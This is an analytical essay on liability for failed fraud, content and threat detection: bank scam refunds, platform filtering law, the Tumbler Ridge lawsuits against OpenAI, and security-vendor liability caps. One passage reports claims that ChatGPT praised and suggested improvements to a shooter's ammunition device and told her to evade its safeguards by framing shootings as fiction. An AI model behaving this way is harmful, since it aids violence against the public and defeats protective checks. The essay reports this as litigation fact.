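A bank's share of the loss affects how strictly it sets its fraud detection. For example, a stricter setting might stop 100 more scams a year, of £2,000 each, but wrongly block 8,000 more payments, each costing £15 in staff time and inconvenience. It would prevent £200,000 of losses for £120,000, so it is worth adopting overall. A bank that bears the whole loss would adopt it, but one that bears half would save only £100,000 and would keep the old setting.

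The stricter setting pays for itself only if the bank bears at least 60% of the loss. It blocks 80 genuine payments for each scam it stops. A bank bearing the whole loss would accept up to 133, and a bank bearing half would accept up to 66.

Although the UK's equal split weakens the incentive for a bank that used to pay most refunds alone, it could still prevent more scams overall if the recipients' banks can stop them more cheaply than the victims' banks can. The other £100,000 of savings goes to the recipients' banks, which can prevent scams by finding the accounts that scammers use to collect the money. Before October 2024, those banks generally refunded nothing and had little financial reason to look for these accounts.

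The result also depends on who bears the £15 cost of each blocked payment. If the bank bears only £6 and customers bear the other £9 through delays, the 8,000 blocked payments cost the bank £48,000, and a bank bearing half the scam losses would adopt the setting after all. But a bank bearing all the scam losses might then block too many payments. It would adopt the setting even if the setting stopped only 30 scams, which would save £60,000 but cost the bank and its customers £120,000 in blocked payments.

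Under Singapore's rules, a bank bears all of the loss if it falls short of its duties and none if it meets them, so using stricter fraud detection settings than the duties require doesn't reduce the compensation it owes. In effect, the regulator chooses the minimum setting and has to weigh missed scams against false alerts itself. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) defends the S$50,000 account-balance threshold by saying that a lower one could cause too many false alerts. Banks still run other fraud checks on smaller accounts.

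### What care means once there are warning signs

Where refunds are not automatic, decisions often depend on whether the bank had any reason to be suspicious. In the New Zealand Banking Ombudsman's *Scam not bank's fault, but follow-up service faulty* (2026), a customer called Marianne sent $5,300 in April 2025 to someone on WhatsApp who claimed to be her daughter. Her bank's fraud system did not flag the payment, and the ombudsman found nothing about the transfer that should have alerted the bank. The ombudsman considered the transfer itself as well as the lack of a flag, which matters because a bank could otherwise protect itself by setting its detector so loosely that it rarely flagged anything.

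The other customer, Tabitha, took a call in August 2025 from someone posing as her bank's fraud team. She installed software that gave the caller remote access to her device, and two payments, of $3,000 and $891, went to a money transfer service. She also left her cards in her letterbox and told the caller her PINs, which led to another $2,304 of purchases. According to Banking Ombudsman's *Bank not liable for scam losses, but did err* (2026), the bank did not have to refund the purchases because she had not taken reasonable care of her cards and PINs. Nor was it at fault for the two transfers, since she had probably consented to them and nothing about them looked suspicious.

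Both banks still paid something because of how they responded after the customer reported the scam. Tabitha's bank emailed the wrong institution and took five days to contact the right one. The $891 was still in the scammer's account when she reported the fraud, so the bank offered to repay it and compensate her for stress. Marianne's bank recovered $153 and offered her $500 for delays and poor communication. As in *Philipp*, the bank's duty was easier to establish once the customer had reported the fraud. Causation was also easier to assess, since the ombudsman could see how much the bank might still have recovered.

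A lawsuit against PNC, an American bank, involves much stronger warning signs. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* describes the claims of Jeffrey Maas, a New Jersey retiree. He says scammers posing as PayPal and PNC staff convinced him that he had received money by mistake and had to return it by buying gold. He alleges that he sat with a PNC employee at his usual branch and wired $300,000, most of his savings, while one of the scammers stayed on the phone, and that the employee asked him no questions. He returned the next day and sent another $90,000.

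In 2026 a New Jersey judge refused to dismiss Maas's case against PNC. Maas has not proved his allegations, and the judge did not decide that PNC was negligent or that banks must block payments that customers have authorised. If Maas's account is accurate, PNC didn't need AI to notice that something was wrong. A fraud model could have flagged the payment to the employee as far outside the customer's normal pattern, but the bank would still have needed a rule about what the employee should do next.

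Asking questions might not have been enough. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before both payments, and her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with one of the companies before. Freezing the account saved the last £250,000. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that AI helps most in preventing fraud when it spots uncertainty early and slows risky payments, giving people time to intervene. A 24-hour hold would probably not have helped the Philipps, because the scammers deceived them for weeks, but it could help someone who has been panicked into paying.

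Warnings can also count against the customer. In June 2026 a Singapore tribunal decided that a man who lost S$3,800 after clicking on a TikTok advertisement had to bear the loss. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) reports that he had ignored several warnings and notifications from his bank, which the tribunal considered gross negligence. If courts follow this reasoning, banks will have a reason to send warnings about nearly everything, and customers may stop reading them, as analysts do when they get too many alerts. A tribunal can discourage this by asking how specific the warning was and how many harmless payments had triggered the same warning.

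### Should refunds be automatic?

One advantage of automatic refunds is that nobody has to prove fault. A victim seldom knows how the bank set its fraud-detection threshold, and finding out could cost more than the victim lost. In the first 18 months of the UK rules, banks closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams.

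Refunds also give banks a reason to improve their detection. Frontier Economics found that losses to authorised scams over the UK's main instant payment system were about 21% (£73 million) lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023. The five banks that had received the highest share of scam money in their total payments cut that share by 52–94%. The five with the lowest share cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

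That pattern fits the argument about incentives but doesn't prove it. Every bank came under the rules at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Banks with unusually high fraud rates might have moved closer to the average even without the rules. But many banks told Frontier Economics that the rules had prompted or sped up their investment in fraud controls.

Scammers may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. UK losses to international authorised scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the rules. The rules cost banks an estimated £44–56 million a year in prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the rules caused the whole increase in international scams, but also reduced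 scams that victims have yet to report, the net effect would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics considers a gain more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rules.

Frost (2026), an adviser at BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, disputes that the policy worked in *Reimbursement didn't reduce APP fraud. It just changed who pays for it*, citing an industry report that shows higher losses in 2025. But that report dates scams by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates them by when they happened. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of those in the 2025 figures probably took place before the refund rules. Because of this delay, Frontier Economics also can't yet say whether investment scams have fallen. The rules didn't increase the total that banks paid in refunds, because banks refunded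 a larger share of a smaller loss.

Critics had also predicted that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. UK banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, but this is weak evidence that customers remained careful. Banks told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to refuse a claim on this ground, and the share they refused ranged from none at some banks to more than a quarter at one. Low awareness of the policy is a better reason to doubt the prediction. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, so most were not relying on it for a refund. Carelessness could still grow as more people learn about it.

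The harm from blocking payments is harder to measure. Frontier Economics found more delays for riskier payments in the UK but little evidence of wider harm, and use of instant payments kept growing. In Singapore, Gan acknowledged in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that many of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate. Customers had already complained to a newspaper about delays to genuine transfers (Association of Banks in Singapore and MAS, *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, 2025).

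Better detection would ease this problem more than any change in who pays. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank where 90% of fraud alerts are false, or nine for each real one. If each wrongly blocked payment costs £15, nine cost £135, and a bank would accept that cost to avoid even half of a £2,000 loss. Singapore's monetary authority plans to begin a study in early 2027 for an AI system that would detect scams across banks (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*). Such a system could spot an account that receives money from victims at several banks, a pattern that no single bank can see in full.

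The strongest objection to making banks pay is that most scams start elsewhere. Singapore's police found that scammers first approached victims on online platforms in 89% of cases in the first half of 2026. Frost complains that platforms bear no liability, while a bank sees only the final payment and not the messages that led to it. This is a good reason to make platforms share the cost, but it does little to justify returning the loss to victims, who can do even less to improve a platform's filters or a bank's detection. The Payment Systems Regulator promised in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

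## What does a platform owe when automated filtering misses harmful content?

A platform seldom owes an individual victim compensation for harmful content that its filter missed. In the United States, courts usually dismiss such claims under Section 230 before considering how careful the platform was. The EU and the UK require platforms to assess their risks and run proportionate systems, but a platform does not break those rules merely by missing one post. The law is less settled when a platform noticed signs of harm. For example, Meta reportedly kept selling advertisements to people it suspected of fraud, and OpenAI did not tell the police when it banned a ChatGPT user who killed eight people months later.

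### How filtering works

Platforms can check uploads against material that people have already identified as illegal. Software turns each image or video into a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of the known material. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture, so the software can treat two similar hashes as a match. OpenAI (2025), for example, uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down images of child sexual abuse.

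Matching can't find new material, so platforms also use classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and score how likely an item is to break the rules. Human reviewers then look at flagged items. A flagged question about a school shooting may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company's reviewers read the surrounding conversation because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent.

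Classifiers learn from old material, so they miss new material more often. In March 2019 a gunman streamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company said its systems had not flagged the video because they had too few examples of such footage, and that flagging everything similar would have overwhelmed its reviewers with video game footage. Once Facebook had the video's hash, it blocked 1.2 million uploads in the first 24 hours. Another 300,000 copies got onto the site, and people had edited the video into more than 800 versions.

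A platform that misses the first live broadcast of an attack has a much better explanation than one that misses an unaltered copy a week later. The second platform is like a deployer whose detector let through a file that the detector's vendor had told every customer to block.

Reviewers are the other weak point. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages. Flagged messages that go unread raise the same questions about staffing as Capita's unanswered alerts.

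### Why American courts seldom reach the question of care

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Because Prodigy moderated its message boards, the court treated it as the publisher of a libel it had missed. The ruling meant that a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Section 230 removed that incentive, but it also protects services that filter badly.

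The Buffalo litigation shows how wide Section 230's protection can be. In May 2022 a teenage gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a predominantly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Twitch, 4chan and other companies. To avoid Section 230, they argued that the products' design had addicted the gunman and radicalised him by recommending racist content. A trial judge let the claims proceed in March 2024.

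In July 2025 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). As Goldman explains in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, the majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 blocks the claim if the recommended posts count as other people's content, and the First Amendment blocks it if the recommendations count as the platform's own expression. The court therefore did not have to decide whether any of the companies had taken reasonable care. The case has since gone to New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute (2026), a free speech organization, filed a brief in July 2026.

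Victims of scam advertisements have had slightly more success, because a platform sells advertisements and makes promises about them. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), two Facebook users said deceptive advertisements had cheated them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim, but not their claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms of service to act against such content. The same month, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman whose image had appeared in fake investment advertisements. Whether Section 230 protected Meta in that case depended partly on how much its advertising tools had contributed to the advertisements, and neither court decided whether Meta had been careless.

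### How Europe judges the whole system

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it learns of it. Governments can't order it to monitor everything its users post. But platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

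A regulator therefore examines how the platform prepared. If a filter misses a video of an attack, the regulator can ask whether the risk assessment covered live streaming, whether the platform had tested the filter on it, and whether enough reviewers understood the language. The miss alone doesn't violate the Act if the platform did all this well. But a platform that did none of it can be in violation even if nobody has been hurt, whereas a negligence claim requires damage.

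The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated filters' accuracy and possible error rates, and the largest platforms must break these figures down by language. The figures can mislead. A platform can easily count the removals it reverses on appeal, but those are false alarms, not harmful posts that the filter missed. To measure misses, people have to check a random sample of what the filter left up. Suppose a filter removes 70 harmful posts in every 100,000, and the sample suggests that 30 more remain. The filter misses 30% of harmful posts, even though more than 99.9% of what users see is harmless.

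The EU's Digital Services Act requires an independent audit of each of the largest platforms at least once a year. If the auditor finds shortcomings, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, but the Act restricts auditors who have recently sold the platform other services.

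The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures, given the provider's size and capacity. The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice that recommend, for example, hash matching for child abuse images on certain riskier services. The law treats a platform that follows the relevant code as complying with the duty, whereas in the United States following industry custom is only some evidence of reasonable care.

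Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover in the EU and the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue in the UK. But the first penalties were for failures that were easier to prove than a poor filter. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, including one for the site's risk assessment. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission came closer to the issue of missed content in October 2025, when it made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal material.

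These laws mainly give powers to regulators, whose fines don't compensate victims. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a violation, but they would have to show that a fault in the platform's system caused their loss. Under the November 2025 agreement on the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, a bank that refunds a scam victim could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

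### Meta's 95% threshold

When a platform sets the threshold at which its filter acts, it decides how much harm to accept. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. When it suspected fraud but was less certain, it charged the advertiser higher prices. In the documents, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion.

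Meta told Which?, a British consumer group, that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months and that it had removed over 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025. Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a newer one. Neither of Meta's figures shows how many scam advertisements it missed. Reports may fall because there are fewer scams or because people stop reporting them, and calculating a catch rate from the 134 million removals would require the total number of scam advertisements.

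The formula for automatic containment also applies to bans, so a 95% threshold is right only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place.

Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudsters, and each fraudster would take $5,000 from users. Banning none of them would cost users $4 million. Banning them all would remove 200 honest businesses, so the bans would be worthwhile unless each of those businesses lost more than $20,000. Some might, since a small shop that depends on Facebook could fail while it waits for an appeal.

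But instead of banning an advertiser, a platform could pause the advertisements until the advertiser proves its identity. If a pause costs an honest business $100 and stops half the fraudsters, it prevents $2,500 of harm per fraudster on average, and is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 4%. So even if 95% is a defensible threshold for bans, it is a poor reason to let an advertiser with a score of 80% continue without a check.

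Higher prices are harder to justify as a precaution. They may deter some fraudsters, but the rest still reach users, and the platform earns more from each of their advertisements. The Reuters investigation by Horwitz and Tham describes one document in which Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion, and another that put revenue from only part of the scam advertising at $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta weighed only those two sums, it would have little reason to lower the threshold. A proper cost-benefit test would include users' losses. The documents also show that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, but worried that an abrupt cut could upset its business projections.

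In the United States, Section 230 may prevent a court from making that comparison in a negligence case. In the EU, a regulator could ask Meta to justify the threshold as part of its measures against risk. It is less clear whether a fraud score of 80% counts as knowledge that would make a platform liable for the advertisement itself. If it did, platforms might avoid calculating scores, much as the rule in *Studco* gives banks a reason not to read their warnings.

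### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's filter had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before it told the police. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Logic, that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting the Canadian police.

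Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but found this account only after her name became public. The company may have been wrong both to leave the first account unreported after detecting it and to miss the second. Whether the second failure was careless depends on facts such as whether she reused an email address, phone number or device.

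Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims at 37. The province sued in September 2026. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, it alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

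OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argues the case involves the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun rules, and that the witnesses and records are there. The location could affect the outcome because Canadian courts have their own law on duties of care and cap damages for pain and suffering.

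The two sides have also disputed whether the chat logs should be public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Corley ordered most of them released on 8 December, but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation, but the judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

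The logs matter because the claimants object to ChatGPT's replies as well as to OpenAI's silence. Corley described the replies to the shooter as a central issue. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device the shooter made "super cute", suggested improvements to it, and advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the claimants could argue that OpenAI made the danger worse, which is an exception to the rule that nobody has to stop a third party from doing harm. Section 230 would also be a weaker defence, because it covers information provided by someone else and ChatGPT wrote the replies.

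OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the first account today under its revised criteria. That doesn't prove the old criteria were negligent, because people who know about a shooting will find the earlier messages more alarming, and American courts generally don't accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence. But O'Leary says OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. If the new criteria were already in use before 10 February, the claimants could ask why OpenAI hadn't applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence.

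### Does detecting a threat create a duty to warn?

The main American precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most states now recognise some version of this duty, according to Fortune (2026).

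The argument for extending therapists' duty to warn to AI companies is that they too may know of a serious threat and be able to report it easily. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the duty could extend to them, but says it must be limited by the company's relationship with the user and the reliability of its information. Unlike a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask questions, a company's reviewer sees only text and may not know the user's real name or whether the user is writing a story.

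The lack of a named victim is another obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), California's supreme court held that a county did not have to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. Unless Van Rootselaar had identified the school or particular people, OpenAI could rely on this case under California law. In a separate lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

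Existing rules set very different triggers for acting:

| Rule | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | A therapist recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger of violence | Take reasonable care to protect the victim |
| US law on child abuse images | A service learns of apparent abuse material | Report it to a national clearing house |
| EU Digital Services Act | A hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly inform the authorities |
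| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Notify the police |
| OpenAI's revised policy | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not stated a target, method or time | Notify the police |

The EU's trigger is the broadest of these for threats of violence, because it requires only suspicion of a crime, which need not be imminent. How far the rule covers private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. A Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

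US law requires services to report the child abuse images they find but not to search for them. Like the rule in *Studco*, this can reward services for not looking. Legislators can reduce this problem by also requiring proportionate detection, as the EU and UK do for some risks.

The case for a duty to warn is strongest when trained staff have read the conversation and concluded that the user is dangerous. An automated flag alone is much weaker evidence. Even after such a staff review, claimants have to prove causation. The Tumbler Ridge families would have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have led the police to take action that would have prevented the shooting about eight months later.

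### The case against strict duties

A strict duty to report would produce many mistaken reports because real attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 plan a serious attack in a given year. The company's filter and reviewers identify 80 of them but also wrongly report one in every 100,000 other users. The police would receive about 5,000 mistaken reports, and fewer than 2% of all reports would concern a real attacker. If the company reduced its mistakes to one in a million, it would still make about 500 mistaken reports, about six for every real attacker reported. Each mistaken report could lead police to send armed officers to the home of someone who had written a violent story or confided an angry thought.

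Automated filters already flag innocent content by mistake. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

If platforms were liable only for the harmful posts they miss, they would wrongly remove more lawful ones, just as a bank that had to bear every scam loss might block too many payments. A platform that handles a billion posts a day and wrongly removes 0.1% of them deletes a million lawful posts daily. A right of appeal helps, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer one, but many people won't bother to use it.

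Monitoring can also do harm when the filter makes no mistakes. People may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts if they expect it to call the police, and then it can't direct them to help. Therapists raised a similar objection to *Tarasoff*. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a response to the Tumbler Ridge case, Geist (2026) argues for making companies be more open about their practices instead of requiring them to report users.

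Openness would also provide some of the evidence needed to set a reporting threshold. Companies could publish how many conversations their reviewers escalated, how many they reported, and how many of those reports the police found serious. If half the reports concerned a real danger, the threshold would probably be too high, because users just below it would also be likely to pose one. If only one in a thousand did, the company would be sending police to many innocent people's homes.

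## When do vendors, model developers or attackers bear the loss instead?

A deployer can seldom pass on its whole loss. The attacker is legally responsible for all of it, but is usually unknown, out of reach or unable to pay. The vendor normally limits its liability by contract, and the deployer may have no contract with the model developer. Claims that a vendor broke a specific promise have often fared better than claims that it was careless. In the EU, individuals, but not companies, will be able to claim for certain kinds of harm against the makers of defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

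### Caps, disclaimers and the economic loss rule

Security vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over a set period, exclude lost profits, and disclaim any promise to catch every attack. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for monitoring, and a missed intrusion costs it $3 million. With a cap of one year's fees, the clinic recovers at most 2% of its loss. If the vendor paid a model developer $5,000 to process the clinic's alerts under a similar cap, the vendor can recover from the developer at most $5,000 of what it pays the clinic.

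The main argument for caps is that they keep the vendor's fee down. If the clinic has a 2% chance of such a loss each year, full cover would cost the vendor $60,000 a year on average, so it would have to double its fee. The clinic would also be paying the vendor to cover risks that the clinic controls, such as unread alerts. But a vendor that risks only its fees has less reason to improve its detector, and the clinic can't improve the detector itself.

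English courts can strike out an unreasonable liability cap in a business's standard terms, but they have upheld some harsh terms. In *Goodlife Foods v Hall Fire Protection* (2018), a food factory bought a fire suppression system for £7,490 and said the system's failure in a fire cost it £6.6 million. The Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excluded the supplier's liability. The supplier had offered to accept more liability for a higher price, and the factory could insure itself.

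Many American courts refuse to enforce a liability cap against claims of gross negligence, as in the Manhattan vault case. But the customer may first have to overcome the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. A casino company faced both a liability cap and the economic loss rule in *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*, a 2016 ruling by the US District Court for the District of Nevada.

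Affinity, which ran eleven casinos, learned of credit card fraud on its systems in October 2013 and hired the security firm Trustwave to find and fix the breach. Soon after Trustwave finished, Affinity discovered its systems were still compromised. It alleged that a second firm found backdoors Trustwave had missed, and that none of Trustwave's recommendations would have kept the attacker out. Trustwave replied that it had agreed to examine only certain parts of the network, according to the security mailing list BreachExchange.

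The judge dismissed the gross negligence claim because Affinity had not identified a duty independent of the contract, as Delaware law required, or alleged that its injury was foreseeable, as Nevada law required. The claims for breach of contract and fraud survived, because the economic loss rule does not protect a company that lies to win a customer. Affinity tried again in October 2016 with an amended complaint that called the investigation "woefully inadequate" (Mealey's, 2016). The judge had to assume that Affinity's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't show that Trustwave did poor work.

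Insurers now bring some of these lawsuits by taking over a customer's claim after paying the loss, which is called subrogation. Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) describes a lawsuit that the insurer ACE filed that September, after paying more than $500,000 over a ransomware attack on a staffing company. ACE alleges that one supplier never set up the extra login check its contract required. It also alleges that Trustwave failed to notify the right people of the incident and that this made the damage worse (*Policyholder Plot Twist*). If that is true, the failure resembles an unread alert, except that the deployer had paid another company to pass the alert on.

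Delaware's supreme court made such claims easier to bring in February 2026, when it revived two lawsuits against the software company Blackbaud over a ransomware attack. Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (2026) explains that insurers can plead many customers' losses together. But the lower court had never ruled on Blackbaud's limits on damages, according to Insurance Business' *Court dismisses insurers' breach claims against Blackbaud over 2020 cyberattack*, so those limits could still reduce any award.

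A larger dispute followed a 2008 theft of more than 88 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment processor. Its insurers paid $30 million and sought the money from Trustwave, which had scanned Heartland's systems and certified its compliance with card-industry rules. In March 2024 a Delaware judge refused to decide the case without a trial. The insurers said the disputed scans fell under a 2005 contract, in which Trustwave promised to reimburse Heartland for some losses. Trustwave said they fell under a 2004 contract with no such promise. A 2007 contract covered the compliance certificate. It made Trustwave liable only for gross negligence and capped that liability at the fees paid, but it also contained a promise to reimburse some losses.

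The parties also disagreed about causation. Trustwave's scans had left out a vulnerable payroll program because it was supposed to be separate from the card network, and their witnesses disagreed about whether a scan would have found the flaw. Heartland had discovered malware in December 2007 but, according to a Trustwave email, told Trustwave only that it had found a vulnerability. If a deployer withholds news of malware, its vendor has a good argument against paying for the loss.

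Some customers win claims against their vendors. A Colorado jury found an IT company liable to an investment firm for misrepresentation and for breaching their cybersecurity agreement. A separate dispute over whether the IT company's insurer had to pay ended in a settlement, which Law360's *ACE American Insurance Company v. All Copy Products, Inc. et al* (2024) lists under January 2026.

The best-known challenge to a cap on a vendor's liability concerns a faulty update, not a missed attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited damages to single-digit millions, which is less than 2% of Delta's estimate.

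Delta sued for gross negligence, among other things, and alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the gross negligence claim proceed, along with a claim for computer trespass and part of a fraud claim. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether the cap would limit Delta's damages.

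Delta's argument would be harder to make about a missed attack. Nearly every careful vendor checks that an update doesn't crash computers, but even careful vendors' detectors miss attacks. A customer would need evidence closer to what was alleged in the vault case, for example that the vendor knew for weeks that its sensors had stopped reporting and told nobody.

### Promises about detection

A vendor that advertises a detection rate it cannot support may have to answer to a regulator as well as to its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and has done so over two AI detectors.

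In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv, which sold AI scanners to schools, had exaggerated their ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. In a 2024 trial in the New York subway, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so fewer than one alert in ten was for a weapon. Nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed.

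Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It paid no fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

The second company, Workado, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, where a coin toss would score 50% if half the texts were by AI. The FTC said the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The settlement, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from claiming accuracy without reliable evidence.

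Private companies can't sue under the FTC Act, but a deployer can use similar evidence in a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The deployer needs a promise specific enough to test, since courts tend to dismiss phrases like "industry-leading protection" as sales talk. It also needs to show more than one missed attack, since a single miss doesn't contradict an advertised catch rate of 98%.

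Vendors can also blame the conditions in which a detector operates. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead in the cafeteria, wounded a second and killed himself. The school used Omnilert's AI software to look for guns in its camera footage, but the software raised no alarm until armed police arrived. School officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading, and Omnilert said the gun was not visible to them.

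If that account is right, the failure was a gap in camera coverage, and the people who placed the cameras may be more responsible than those who trained the model. But a vendor that knows its software needs a clear view at short range should tell the buyer. A victim's family would want to find out what Omnilert told the school about range and who approved the camera positions. They would also have to prove that an alert would have come early enough to help, which is difficult if a gunman draws his weapon seconds before firing.

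Omnilert's software has also raised a dangerous false alarm. In October 2025, at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, it flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. Security staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not notice the cancellation, and armed police handcuffed the 16-year-old. As with platforms, making vendors liable only for missed threats would encourage more false alarms like this one.

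### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI that customers use over the internet, as a product. Some open-source software is exempt.

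A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety and, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. The rule on failed purpose could apply directly to an attack detector, but no court has interpreted it yet. It probably won't make every missed attack a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect detector, but a miss rate far above that of similar products would be good evidence of one.

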